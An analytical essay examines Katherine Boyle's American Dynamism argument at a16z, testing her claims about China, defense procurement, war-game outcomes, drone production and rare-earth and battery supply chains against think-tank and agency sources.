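# Katherine Boyle on AI and the technological race with China

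## Katherine Boyle, American Dynamism and the growing place of China in her argument

Katherine Boyle is an American venture capitalist and a general partner at the Silicon Valley firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). She coined the name American Dynamism and cofounded the firm's practice of that name, which invests in companies that support the US national interest, especially in aerospace, defense, manufacturing and infrastructure. Since 2022 she has argued in essays, speeches and interviews that American strength depends on such companies. China was a small part of that argument at first and is now a much larger one. She also discusses AI, though she talks more about what the United States can build than about whose AI models are best.

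Boyle was a reporter at The Washington Post before she became an investor. She moved to Silicon Valley in 2014 and took an MBA at Stanford. Gilbert and Rosenthal's *American Dynamism (with Katherine Boyle)* lists Founders Fund as her first venture firm. She then became a partner at General Catalyst, where she co-led the seed practice, which makes early investments in new companies. According to the notes to the Shawn Ryan Show's *SRS #216 Katherine Boyle*, the companies she backed there included Vannevar Labs and Anduril, the weapons maker that Palmer Luckey cofounded. She joined a16z in 2021.

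Her official biography, a16z's *Katherine Boyle*, lists seats on three startup boards: Apex Space, which makes satellites; Hadrian Automation, which runs automated factories for aerospace and defense parts; and Northwood Space, which builds ground stations for satellites. She also attends board meetings as a nonvoting observer at Saronic Technologies, which makes uncrewed boats, and Castelion, which makes hypersonic missiles. She sits on the boards of FedEx and the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University.

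All five startups and the funds behind them stand to gain if Washington accepts her argument. In *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* (March 2025), Boyle and David Ulevitch, her fellow general partner in the practice, put the American Dynamism fund at $600 million. The newest fund has $1.176 billion, according to a16z's *About Us*. This financial interest doesn't make her wrong, but what Boyle says the military needs is usually also what her companies sell, so readers should want support for her claims from people who don't own shares in those companies.

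### Venture capital and the Pentagon's way of buying

A venture capital firm raises money from large investors, buys stakes in young private companies, and profits if those companies later go public or are bought. Most of them disappoint, but Boyle told the defense podcaster Eric Lofgren in an interview, Acquisition Talk's *Katherine Boyle* (2022), that a single company can earn back an entire fund, so good investors put a lot of money into a few companies and keep backing the ones that do well. The companies raise money in rounds (seed, then Series A, then Series B), and the money from each round has to last roughly 18 to 24 months. By Series B, investors expect to see customers buying the product in quantity.

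The US military does not buy on that schedule, and Lofgren put the wait for new money at three to five years. Its process for deciding what to buy, from whom and on what terms is called procurement. The largest contracts go to prime contractors, or primes, companies such as Lockheed Martin that hold a main weapons contract directly with the military. The primes and the thousands of smaller suppliers beneath them, along with their factories and workers, make up the defense industrial base. Boyle traces the primes' present size to the 1990s, when defense companies merged as budgets looked set to fall after the Cold War.

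In 2022, Boyle complained about the gap between a startup's first small defense contract and a large one. The Pentagon, she said, announced research awards to 2,500 companies, when the country would be lucky to have 50 good ones, and then gave the production contracts to the primes, the large established defense contractors. A startup could have a working prototype and admirers in the military and still fail at Series B because nobody had placed a substantial order. People in the field call this gap the "valley of death". Boyle proposed taking $100 million that might have gone to a thousand companies and giving five of them $20 million each. Berkenstock (2025), in *Enhancing the Warfighter's Pipeline*, published by the Hoover Institution, finds that many defense startups still stall between prototype and production.

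American officials aren't in the habit of picking winners, but Boyle told Lofgren that the government would have to pick five because "it is what China always does." China, she said, selects the best companies and forces them to work with the state, whereas the United States, being capitalist, would have to pay them. She named no Chinese company or program, and even if China picks winners, that doesn't show it picks them well. Her better reason, drawn from venture capital, is that a handful of production contracts would be enough to convince private investors that the military is a real customer.

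Lofgren objected that many of the new companies could not handle a large production contract, and that many make subsystems rather than whole weapons. Boyle answered that the prime contractors are better at process but would take ten years and would not deliver good software. She may be right, but her answer does not settle whether a startup can manufacture at scale.

### The 2022 essay

The practice's founding text, *Building American Dynamism* (Boyle, 2022), appeared the same month, on January 14. It starts from the columnist Ross Douthat's book *The Decadent Society*, which finds four signs of Western malaise: failing institutions, economic and technological stagnation, falling birth rates and a derivative culture. Boyle agrees about the institutions, citing the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the trust that schools and the medical establishment lost during the pandemic. She disagrees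 about technology, noting that the six most valuable US companies were by then all technology companies, while none of the top six had been in 1996. She concludes that the way out of stagnation is for technologists to start companies that do what government does badly.

Boyle uses "the national interest" broadly, to cover problems "from national security and public safety to housing and education", and a company can serve it without selling anything to the government. One example is the freight company Flexport, whose chief executive, Ryan Petersen, took a boat out during the 2021 backlog at the Port of Long Beach and proposed fixes on Twitter. She excludes "govtech", products that make the bureaucracy slightly more efficient, but gives no other test for what would not qualify. In *Investing in American Dynamism*, the note that launched the practice, Ulevitch and Boyle (2022) name nine sectors,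 from aerospace to housing. They add that the list is not complete, and they do not mention China.

Boyle gives three reasons for starting such companies now. Private capital is available and, she thinks, better managed than public money; talented young people who once went into public service are joining startups; and government officials, who use good software at home, have begun to want it at work. To support the point about capital, she compares roughly $1 trillion of US venture investment over two decades with $6 trillion for the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan, and attributes the different outcomes to incentives. The comparison is poor because a war and a portfolio of startups have different aims, and nobody knows how venture capitalists would have done in Afghanistan.

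Boyle mentions China by name once in the essay, in the passage on talent. She writes that a country without a culture of public service will struggle against rivals with "effectively mandatory public service in the technology sector, such as China". She made the same point to Lofgren, that China can order its best engineers to work for the state while the United States has to attract them. The essay doesn't discuss Chinese factories, Taiwan or AI. In the Lofgren interview she did compare military technology, and worried that America's adversaries were good at software and AI while the primes were not.

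### How China moved toward the center

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, a little under six weeks after the essay, though Boyle put the gap at three weeks in an interview at WSJ Invest Live that a16z (2026) published. She treats the invasion as the event that made defense investing respectable. In a16z's *David Ulevitch, Katherine Boyle, Ben & Marc*, she and her partners cite Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract that Google gave up after its employees revolted, as an example of the hostility before the invasion.

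By November 15, 2023, when Boyle spoke at the Defense Ventures Summit in Washington, she was describing the United States as already under attack. A16z posted an extract of the speech as *How to Win the Fight for America* (2023), and The Free Press, on whose board she sat until its sale in 2025, ran it in full. Boyle (2023) lists ways to "win a war against America" without firing a shot, several of which involve China. Americans could cede their role as the world's exporter of innovation to China. They could let fentanyl made by "an adversary that still remembers the Opium Wars" cross the border, give that adversary access to teenagers through TikTok, and put billions of dollars into the Chinese Communist Party's technology ecosystem and call it ordinary business.

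Most of the list, though, is about Americans. She blames companies that have grown too big to fail, crime in the cities, restrictions on speech, and universities she considers sympathetic to Hamas, and she cites a poll in which fewer than 30 percent of respondents called patriotism important. She concludes that if the United States loses, it will be because it doubts itself, not because it lacks the know-how to build missiles and drone swarms. By late 2023, then, she saw China as an enemy, but she did not mention AI here, and what she feared was still close to the decadence of the 2022 essay.

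Early in 2024, Boyle moderated a session on China at a16z's American Dynamism Summit. Nearly all the claims about Taiwan, TikTok and trade in the transcript, *The China Threat* (Boyle, 2024), belong to her guests, Representatives Mike Gallagher and Jake Auchincloss of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Her own contribution was an observation about her industry. She said that no one was talking about China when she moved to Silicon Valley ten years earlier, or even five years before the session, but that some founders had now made it the focal point of their business. "No one" is surely too strong, since she had backed Anduril herself by the later of those dates. Her remark is more believable as a report of what investors and founders were newly willing to say in public, which she was well placed to notice.

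In 2025, Boyle and her practice began to discuss China and American industry together. The March episode with Ulevitch covered great power competition, and the practice's annual list of 50 companies focused on the Indo-Pacific. In May, Boyle, Hays and Coogan discussed procurement reform and reindustrialization, the rebuilding of domestic manufacturing, in *Startups & Defense* (2025). MCJ's *The Rise of American Dynamism with a16z*, an interview with Boyle and her colleague Erin Price-Wright, included segments on the American and Chinese technology stacks and on dependence on China for batteries.

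Her view of procurement hardened over the same period. In 2022 she told Lofgren that the procurement laws were fine and that the culture needed to change. In September 2025 she and Senator Sheehy, a Republican, signed an opinion piece, *US could lose next major war due to Pentagon's 'broken' acquisition system* (Sheehy and Boyle, 2025), which backed reforms in that year's defense authorization bill. She had earlier presented procurement problems as a danger to startups, and through them to the country, but now argued that they could lose the US a war.

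### What "the race with China" can mean

People who talk about a technological race with China may mean any of several contests. One is over model quality, or which country has the most capable frontier models, the leading general-purpose AI systems. Another is over adoption, or how many people, companies, armies and foreign governments use a country's AI. A third is over production, the capacity to make physical goods such as drones, ships, missiles and their parts, and to replace them when they are lost. A country could lead in one contest and trail in another, for example if it had the best model but lacked the factories to replace its drones.

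Speakers at a16z's events use all of these meanings, which makes it easy to attribute someone else's position to Boyle. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, argued on a16z's podcast that American models must both be the best and have the largest market share, since excellent models that nobody uses count for little. *China Has Mass. Can America Catch Up?* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2025) covers the production meaning. In it, the firm's founders and two defense executives discuss why the United States can out-innovate China but not out-produce it. Boyle took part in neither conversation.

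Boyle herself emphasizes production, most clearly in the interview of February 2026. Asked what a16z was investing in, she talked about attritable systems (weapons and vehicles cheap enough for the military to lose in large numbers) and about companies that can go from making one to ten to 10,000 as fast as possible. She gave Elon Musk the most credit for training two generations of engineers to design for manufacture, an ability she said the country had lost as talent moved into software. She also complained that many of the simple parts in American drones come from China. She mentioned AI only in passing, as something the older contractors are desperate to buy, along with critical parts.

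This differs from what she said in 2022, when she called SpaceX and Tesla software companies and told Lofgren flatly that Silicon Valley would not invest in firms that subcontract to Lockheed Martin. By 2026 she was praising startups that sell components to Lockheed and Raytheon. The change partly answers Lofgren's objection, since a company that makes a good subsystem no longer has to become a prime contractor to be worth investing in. It also fits her current portfolio, as all five startups where she has a board seat make hardware or the parts and ground equipment that hardware needs.

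She still uses the other meanings. On stage in March 2026, she described AI as zero-sum and asked Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, how the United States could win "this AI race against the PRC" (a16z, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race*, 2026). Her question began with how to keep the Pentagon in the lead on AI, which concerns who puts the technology to use at least as much as who has the best model. Two months later a16z released her conversation with a State Department official about AI as a security priority and a means of influence abroad (Rogers and Boyle, *Sarah Rogers*, 2026).

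## Her claim that industrial capacity would decide a war with China

Boyle puts production first because she expects a war between the United States and China to be a war of mass, decided largely by how many weapons each side can field and replace. She explained this in two conversations in 2025, the MCJ interview and a discussion with her partners that a16z published as *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*. She told MCJ that the big difference between the two countries in a future conflict is that "China can produce at rapid pace and the US just can't."

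### The argument, from cheap drones to factories

Boyle starts with the price of weapons. Exquisite systems, such as stealth bombers and aircraft carriers, are very capable, expensive weapons that a military buys in small numbers. Boyle likes to fund the opposite, attritable systems. She told her partners that if a thousand-dollar drone can take out a system worth hundreds of millions, "that changes the economics of war", especially in a war of mass. She draws this lesson from Ukraine.

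Because many drones miss, the expected cost per kill, which is the price of a drone divided by its chance of success, is a better measure than the price of one drone. For example, a hypothetical $1,000 drone that succeeds once in 20 tries costs an average of $20,000 per kill. At one success in 1,000 tries, the cost rises to $1 million, which is still far less than the value of a $100 million target. But a low price doesn't help if the drone can't reach the target.

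Armies use up cheap weapons quickly, so Boyle concludes that these weapons favor whoever can keep making them. In a long war, factories can matter more than the opening stock. For example, a hypothetical army has 1,000 missiles and fires 500 a month. If its factories make 50 a month, the stock shrinks by 450 a month and lasts about 2.2 months. If they make 400, it shrinks by 100 a month and lasts ten months.

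Boyle says China has such factories and the United States can't make attritable systems as cheaply, as quickly or in the same numbers, but she gave no figures. Cancian, Cancian and colleagues put China's shipbuilding capacity at 230 times America's in *Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base*, a set of slides for Congress from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Price-Wright, Boyle's colleague, said in the MCJ interview that cheap labor no longer explains China's lead. She said a new Chinese factory might have 500 people on the floor on its first day and five a few months later.

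The last step in Boyle's argument ties military production to civilian manufacturing. She told MCJ that a country can't have a broad manufacturing system without a broad defense one. Her argument also depends on the reverse: a country that makes few ordinary industrial goods will struggle to make weapons. The CSIS slides partly support this. They list shortages of castings, forgings, ball bearings, electricians and metalworkers, which civilian industry also uses. But they also list solid rocket motors, which have few civilian buyers, so a general revival of American manufacturing would not by itself fix the supply of missiles.

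### Why she thinks the factories left

Boyle gave her fullest account of the decline in a 2022 email interview with the economics writer Noah Smith, published on Noahpinion as *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist*. She left trade and industrial policy mostly to Smith and focused on causes she thought people discussed too little. She said both parties had told Americans for 30 years that their worth depended on borrowing for a four-year degree, so people who might have become machinists went to college instead. She also said that private equity firms had made money by merging companies and laying off workers, that companies had moved production abroad, and that the technology industry had been busy with consumer products and other kinds of infrastructure.

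Defense companies began merging in the 1990s, and she said in the same interview that about half had merged or closed by 1996. She cited a report that another 17,000 left the industry or were sold between 2001 and 2015. Officials in Washington barely objected because they expected consolidation to save money.

The point about college may explain why manufacturers have trouble hiring now. It is less convincing as a reason for the original decline, since American manufacturers cut millions of jobs in the 2000s and so were not short of workers. Offshoring fits that period better, and by 2025 Boyle was putting it first, telling her partners that "we've exported our manufacturing". Marc Andreessen, the firm's cofounder, went further in that conversation and blamed explicit policy decisions over 40 years. He doesn't expect the old factories or jobs to return, and wants the country to build automated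 plants for new products such as robots. Boyle had also hoped in 2022 that software would bring manufacturing back, but she talked more about making machining a well-paid, respected job.

### Chinese parts in Ukraine

Boyle cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that China is pulling further ahead. She told MCJ that she had just been on the Ukrainian border with people working for the US government and learned that China was the main supplier to both sides. Ukrainians building equipment in the trenches order parts from China, she said, and Russia depends heavily on Chinese manufacturing. She later told her partners that this had built up the industrial bases supplying the war in a way that America's had not been.

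Chinese parts plausibly reach both armies, and the CSIS slides also mention growing Chinese aid to Russia. Checking the stronger claim that China is the "main supplier" would require knowing what share of the motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers in each side's drones comes from China, including parts that pass through other countries. Boyle gave no such figures and named no supplier, so her evidence is testimony from people close to the war.

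Her claim that China has expanded its production "dramatically" because of the war needs even more support. China already dominated the market for small consumer drones before 2022, so its factories may have filled many of the orders with existing capacity. Rising exports of drone parts would not be enough to prove her claim. New plants or production lines built because of the war would be better evidence.

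Boyle also makes American industry sound less active than it was. The slides describe a US industrial base "surging" as Washington sent weapons to Ukraine and Israel, with more money, three shifts at existing plants and new facilities. Some of the industrial base did grow, but American companies did not learn from that how to make small drone motors cheaply, which is her real worry.

### Did the United States lose every war game?

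Looking back at 2016 and 2017, Boyle told MCJ that the United States had lost every war game against China because of a lack of production. She cited *The Kill Chain*, a 2020 book by Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Brose's claim is slightly weaker. Hammes (2021), in a review also titled *The Kill Chain*, quotes him as saying that the United States had lost "almost every single time" over the past decade.

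They differ more on the cause. The Washington Examiner's *How China is positioning to neuter America's military status as top dog* quotes and summarizes how Brose thinks a war would go. China would blind or destroy American satellites and hit American planes with missiles before they could take off, and US aircraft carriers would have to stay out of range. If the United States lost its planes this way, slow factories would not be the cause of its defeat.

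Brose criticizes the procurement system, partly for failing to develop technology quickly and at scale. According to Hammes, he also blames a defense industry closed to newcomers, a rift between the Pentagon and technology companies, and a failure of imagination. His main thesis is that the winner is the side with the fastest and most effective kill chain, the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Large numbers of autonomous weapons are part of his remedy, so the book gives some support to Boyle's point about production, but unlike her, he doesn't treat production as the whole explanation.

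Most of the games Brose has in mind are classified, so the public can't check them. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports the results of an unclassified CSIS game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. CSIS ran the game 24 times, usually covering about three weeks of fighting. Players chose each side's strategy, and fixed rules based on past campaigns and weapons data determined the outcome of combat.

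The team ran its most likely scenario three times. China lost decisively twice, and the third run ended in a stalemate that was going against China. China also lost both runs that used assumptions more favorable to the United States. The other 19 runs used assumptions more favorable to China. Many of them ended in stalemate, and China won outright only in two extreme cases. In one, Taiwan fought alone and Taipei fell after ten weeks. The team designed the other to find out what a Chinese victory would require. In that case, Japan stayed neutral and kept American aircraft off its bases, and China also neutralized the US bombers.

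Winning meant heavy losses. In each run of the most likely scenario, the United States lost two aircraft carriers, between 7 and 20 other major warships, and between 168 and 372 aircraft. China lost an average of 138 major ships, including about 90 percent of its large amphibious ships.

Cancian and colleagues give several reasons why classified games might turn out worse for the United States. Many cover only the first few days, before reinforcements arrive. Some are designed to find weaknesses in American plans or shake officers out of complacency, and a panel decides the results of many by judgment. A long run of losses in such games is therefore a poor forecast. The CSIS results also depend on assumptions, above all that Taiwan resists, that the United States joins within days and that Japan lets it fight from bases there. But they are enough to refute the idea that the United States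 always loses.

### Missiles, and the length of the war

The game's results support Boyle's claim more strongly on ammunition. In every run of the most likely scenario, American forces used up their stock of about 450 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles within a week. According to Seth Jones of CSIS, quoted in Defense Daily, the United States typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles of all kinds in three weeks. Cancian and colleagues rank buying more long-range anti-ship missiles as the top procurement priority.

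But faster factories would hardly have helped during that week. According to the slides, such missiles take roughly two years to produce. Even if a factory delivered 400 a month from the first day of the war, a stock of 450 that would otherwise last seven days would last about nine. The number of missiles the United States built before the war is what matters at this stage. The missile also isn't an attritable drone. It has a range of 600 km, and bombers can launch it from beyond the reach of Chinese air defenses.

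Production during the war matters more if the fighting goes on. In their slides, Cancian and colleagues estimate how long the United States would need to replace its losses with factories working at surge rates:

| | US losses | Planned output per year | Surge output per year | Years to replace losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Large surface warships | 15 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
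| Attack submarines | 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Stealth fighters | 150 | 78 | 120 | 5.6 |

The replacement times are so long because the estimates include only the production a surge would add to existing plans. For carriers that is 0.05 of a ship a year, so replacing two takes 40 years. The fighter estimate also includes two years for production to get going. The Navy could partly offset the loss by keeping old ships in service longer, but no plausible surge would replace the fleet during the war. These figures are better evidence for Boyle's worry than the win-loss record she cited.

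Two other public exercises add limited evidence. One, which Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick ran for Congress in 2023, covered six days of war. Most American forces near the fighting survived because they had spread out and had advanced base defenses. The Chinese team cut off exports of materials used in US weapons. The three ran the exercise only once and call its results preliminary.

CSIS's *Lights Out?* describes a newer game in which China blockades Taiwan instead of invading. After 26 runs, CSIS concluded that China could cause serious hardship, particularly by attacking the energy supply, but that a blockade would be risky and could grow into a large war. Early findings in the slides suggest that one ship a day could keep Taiwan's people alive, but that keeping the economy running would be difficult. In such a conflict, fuel stocks and cargo ships might matter more than how many drones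 either side has.

### Distance, allies and software

Ukraine may also be a poor guide to a war in the Pacific. Ukraine's allies can send weapons overland, and Russia has not been able to stop them, whereas China can surround Taiwan. In one run of the CSIS invasion game, the United States tried to fly in an Army brigade, and China destroyed two of its three battalions in the air. Taiwan would at first have to fight with what was already on the island, however fast factories in Ohio were working.

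Distance can also make a large stock of weapons useless. The slides list about 4,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, more than enough for the whole game, but American forces fired few of them because the ships carrying them were mostly out of range until the fourth week. The cost-per-kill formula fails in this case because having more missiles doesn't help if they can't reach the target.

Some of the weapons that did help were complex and expensive. Submarines got inside China's defenses and sank many ships, and bombers did heavy damage from a distance. Access to Japanese bases mattered more than any purchase. Some useful measures were simple, such as hardened aircraft shelters. About 90 percent of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were on the ground. Cancian and colleagues estimate that 400 shelters would cost $2.4 billion. Shelters force China to use a missile on each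 plane instead of destroying several with one.

Better software could also make up for having fewer missiles. Under the game's standard assumptions, about 5.6 percent of subsonic cruise missiles hit the ships they were aimed at, or about one in 18. When the team assumed that ship defenses worked badly, 25 percent hit. That increase helps the attacker as much as having more than four times as many missiles, so software that helped missiles get past defenses could make up for a great deal of factory output. A16z makes a similar case in the notes to one episode of its podcast, *American Dynamism*, predicting that "software, agility, and innovation" will define future warfare. Boyle was still calling SpaceX a software company in the MCJ interview.

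Boyle's best reply is that many of these advantages also depend on quantity. The submarines were effective, but there weren't enough of them, and the bombers ran out of their best missiles. In many of the longer runs, China also used up most or all of the missiles it needed to hit distant air bases. Cancian and colleagues write that if they had continued the stalemates, the result would have depended on which side could better supply its forces, from stocks or new shipments. A long war would therefore test the industrial strength that Boyle worries about, although the United States would still have to get its supplies past the Chinese navy.

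Industrial capacity could decide a long war, and what each country builds beforehand would shape a short one. But the CSIS game supports buying anti-ship missiles and submarines more than trying to match China's drone numbers. Cancian and colleagues also call hypersonic missiles niche weapons because their cost keeps stocks small, so the case for Castelion, one of Boyle's interests, depends on whether it can make them cheaply in large numbers.

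### The 2027 scenario

Boyle's practice at a16z built its 2025 list of notable companies, *The American Dynamism 50*, around the war she fears. The list opens with a scenario set in 2027 in which China moves into Taiwan. Shipments of batteries and motors to the United States stop overnight. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, shuts down, Russia cuts off gas exports, and markets plunge. The firm then presents 50 companies that it says could help prevent such a war or limit the damage.

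It sorts the threats into four areas. For defense, its examples include Castelion's missiles, Anduril's drones and Saronic's uncrewed boats. Hadrian's automated machining is one response to lost manufacturing, and satellites from SpaceX and Astranis would keep supply chains connected if ordinary communications failed. For energy, it lists Radiant's small nuclear reactors and Base Power's home batteries. Some choices are a stretch, such as Arc, which makes electric boats for consumers and is included because its technology "could have future applications in maritime security".

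The firm calls the scenario a tabletop exercise, but it has no opposing player, no rules and no way for the companies' products to fail, so it is closer to a promotional story. Boyle was fairly open about this with MCJ, saying that the list follows a yearly theme instead of ranking the best companies, that the firm should probably be more methodical, and that the list is partly for people in Washington. She described the scenario as one the Pentagon plays out every day, a war of mass in 2027, "if that is indeed the year it would happen".

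An invasion in 2027 would leave little time for the remedy to work. A long-range missile ordered when the list came out in 2025 would arrive in about 2027, and Cancian and colleagues report that fixing key weaknesses in the defense industrial base will take five years or more. The United States would therefore fight mostly with weapons it already had or had ordered by 2025.

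## Supply chains and who should rebuild them

Drone factories need parts, and many of those parts come from China. Boyle's partner David Ulevitch explained in the a16z conversation how this had widened the firm's investments. Anduril needs motors, which come from China, and making them in the United States takes minerals and therefore mines. Drones also need batteries, which require their own minerals, and all of these factories need electricity. The firm's investment practice began with weapons makers and now also looks at mining and power generation.

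Ulevitch said China had already used this dependence against the firm. Three a16z companies are on China's "unreliable entities list", he said, and China has barred them from buying its batteries. He didn't name them or say how they coped. The ban was a serious warning if they had to stop production, but only a nuisance if they switched to Korean or Japanese suppliers within weeks.

### How much China controls

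Price-Wright told MCJ that Chinese companies make over 99 percent of the world's batteries and that China does 99 percent of rare-earth processing. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong permanent magnets in electric motors. She also said that batteries contain them, but lithium-ion batteries depend on other materials, such as lithium and graphite.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization in Paris, publishes lower numbers. The battery figures below come from its *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). The rare-earth figures come from its *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* and, for 2025, its *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

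| Measure | Chinese share | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries, by place of production | over 80% | 2025 |
| Electric-car batteries worldwide, by company | almost 75% | 2025 |
| Electric-car batteries in the US, by company | just over 5% | 2025 |
| Mining of magnet rare earths | 60% | 2024 |
| Refining of magnet rare earths | 91% | 2024 |
| Rare-earth refining | 85% | 2025 |
| Permanent magnets | 94% | 2024 |

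Price-Wright was far off on finished batteries, since Japan's Panasonic alone supplied over 40 percent of those in American-made electric cars in 2025. She was closer to right about their materials. China makes almost all the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the cheap type in more than half of new electric vehicles. The IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026) estimates that over 70 percent of electric vehicles built outside China rely on Chinese batteries or components, so a Korean-owned plant in the United States may still have to close if Chinese materials stop arriving.

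None of these figures is specific to drone batteries. Electric vehicles take more than 70 percent of all lithium-ion batteries, so world totals are a poor guide to whether a drone maker can find a light, powerful battery outside China.

Her rare-earth figure is a smaller exaggeration. Mining is the least concentrated stage. China mined 270,000 metric tons in 2025 and the United States mined 51,000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates the world total at 390,000 tons, which gives China about 69 percent. China's share of refining was over 90 percent in 2023 and has since fallen because of new American projects and higher Malaysian output.

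The 99 percent figure is about right for a few metals. USGS (2026) reports that China supplied 70 percent of American yttrium imports directly, but that nearly all the imported metal and compounds came from concentrates processed in China. According to Mining.com's *Insight*, in 2025 the Australian company Lynas became the first commercial producer of separated dysprosium and terbium outside China. Magnet makers often add both metals to improve performance.

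A supplier with 85 percent of a market can also do nearly as much damage as one with 99 percent if the rest is already sold. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them, and some carmakers cut production or closed plants for a time. China later granted licenses, and exports recovered. That October it announced wider controls that would also have covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, but then suspended them until November 2026.

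### Which dependencies are a security problem

Ulevitch's way of tracing a drone back through its parts has no natural end. Almost every product leads back to a mine and a power plant, so almost any industrial company could claim to serve national security. O'Hanlon, Wosińska and colleagues, in *Building greater resilience and capacity in the US national security industrial base*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, propose a stricter test. They treat a supply chain as a security matter only if it meets three conditions:

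- An adversary could disrupt it and so rapidly threaten lives, national defense or essential parts of the economy.
- The country could not quickly find substitutes.
- Neither allies nor domestic investment could provide extra capacity in time.

Rare earths stand out on this test because defense, power grids, communications and medicine all need them and new supply takes years. Solar panels don't qualify, even though China dominates that industry too, because losing its panels would slow the building of new solar plants without endangering many people. Most consumer goods also fail the test, since people can keep using what they have. That would rule out electric bicycles, which Andreessen gave as an example of what new American factories should make.

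Batteries matter to both consumers and the military. A shortage of electric-car batteries would be an inconvenience, but the military can't wait for the batteries that power its radios and drones. A 2022 Pentagon review listed batteries as one of four areas of particular weakness.

Energy, the last link in Ulevitch's chain, is largely a domestic problem. Price-Wright told MCJ that a new solar project could in theory wait 20 years to connect to the grid, partly because of permits and partly because the country doesn't make enough transformers. O'Hanlon and colleagues put China's share of high-power transformers in the United States at about 10 percent. They worry more that someone could sabotage those transformers through their software than that China would stop selling them.

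### Taiwan's chips

Drones also need chips, and Taiwan makes most advanced chips. At the 2024 summit session, Boyle asked the two congressmen, Gallagher and Auchincloss, how they would respond to a catastrophic disruption of Taiwan's chip production, but she offered no answer of her own.

Gallagher said that even a blockade would cost the world economy trillions of dollars. He then questioned the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. He wondered whether making chips at home, which is supposed to help deter China, might instead make Taiwan a more attractive target because it would matter less to the United States. He asked whether the money would have been better spent on making an invasion impossible.

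His other arguments weaken this one. He said that losing Taiwan would leave the United States unable to keep its treaty commitments to Japan and the Philippines, and that America should defend a working democracy. Both reasons would still hold even if every advanced chip came from Arizona. Domestic factories would also limit the damage if deterrence failed, something weapons for Taiwan can't do.

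O'Hanlon and colleagues consider it a security imperative to have enough chips for weapons and critical infrastructure, but think it is less crucial to protect the supply for consumer goods. They cite projections that the United States will have more than a quarter of advanced chip manufacturing by 2032, and are more concerned about basic chips and the chemicals that chipmakers import.

Auchincloss didn't answer the question directly, but later in the session he said that cutting-edge chips are among the few technologies the United States should protect by every available means, and that he was not yet persuaded of "basically anything else". He warned that a longer list would become "an excuse for lobbying", with every industry explaining how strategic it is, and would make the economy less dynamic. He had said earlier that 90 percent of the questions that matter in the competition are about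 America, such as research funding, immigration, infrastructure and teenagers' math scores. The figure is rhetorical, but the wait to connect a solar plant is a good example of what he meant.

### Boyle's remedy

Boyle wants private companies to do most of the rebuilding. She told MCJ that it is "almost impossible to compete with the private sector" of the United States, because no other country offers ambitious people equity and so much money for risky projects. She said the government had the capacity to do big things in the 1940s, but that capacity has since moved to private companies, and the country has to use it "for state good". Price-Wright added that America can't copy Chinese industrial policy because a new administration may undo what the last one started.

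Motors and batteries look like commodities, which rarely earn the returns that venture investors need. Boyle argued that a company selling an ordinary part can still be worth backing if nobody can copy its factory. She summed this up with a phrase she credits to Elon Musk, "the factory is the product". The Chinese company CATL, the world's largest battery maker, supports her argument. It had an operating margin of 18 percent in 2025, according to the IEA, while its Korean rivals struggled. But CATL already has such factories, and an American startup would have to beat it.

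Startups also need a buyer, so Boyle wants the military to buy faster. In the a16z conversation she criticized a "Soviet style" procurement system in which the Pentagon chooses weapons on five-year cycles, has them produced over ten years and tries to predict the future as China does. When Andreessen asked whether the Pentagon really ran on five-year plans, she qualified this, saying that it depends on the program and that some contracts run for three to five years and others for ten.

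Her criticism is fair for drones. Andreessen pointed out that both armies in Ukraine change their technology quickly, and a buyer that fixes a design years in advance will probably get an obsolete one. But a company building a magnet plant needs to know that there will still be demand for magnets in six years. Boyle herself asked in 2022 for programs of record, which have their own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget.

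O'Hanlon and colleagues recommend multiyear purchases. They point out that after the worst of COVID-19, demand for emergency supplies collapsed, new factories closed and buyers went back to cheap imports. The Pentagon should make its choices faster and then commit to them for longer.

### The 2022 warning and the reforms since

In a 2022 interview with Noahpinion, Boyle said she feared that private capital and the best software engineers would go elsewhere unless defense startups won real production contracts and programs of record within 18 months. That deadline passed around the end of 2023. Capital didn't leave her own firm, whose newest American Dynamism fund is much larger than the earlier one. In 2025, Berkenstock still found many startups stalling before production, so investors seem to have been more patient than Boyle expected.

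Federal policy has since moved closer to her position. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to favor commercial products and to put one official in charge of each portfolio of related weapons, with more freedom to make trade-offs among them. That December, President Trump signed a defense authorization act that put further procurement reforms into law.

These changes should speed up decisions, but factories may still respond slowly. Matisek, in *China-Proofing the American Industrial Base*, gives the example of artillery shells. The United States made about 14,000 a month before the war in Ukraine and set a target of 100,000. By February 2026, after the Pentagon had spent $6 billion, the Army could make only 56,000 a month because of shortages of explosives, fuzes, tooling and skilled workers.

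### Andreessen's "more like us"

When people say the United States should be more like China, with more planning and state control, Andreessen asks what would happen if it became "more like us" and relied more on innovation and entrepreneurship. He thinks this is how America won the Cold War and how it would win another. Boyle then applied the idea to the Pentagon. In 2022, though, she had cited China's habit of picking winners as a reason for the United States to do the same.

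Andreessen concedes that central direction has some advantages for a country that wants 20 million tanks or a billion phones. This is a large concession because a war of mass would require enormous numbers of identical motors and batteries.

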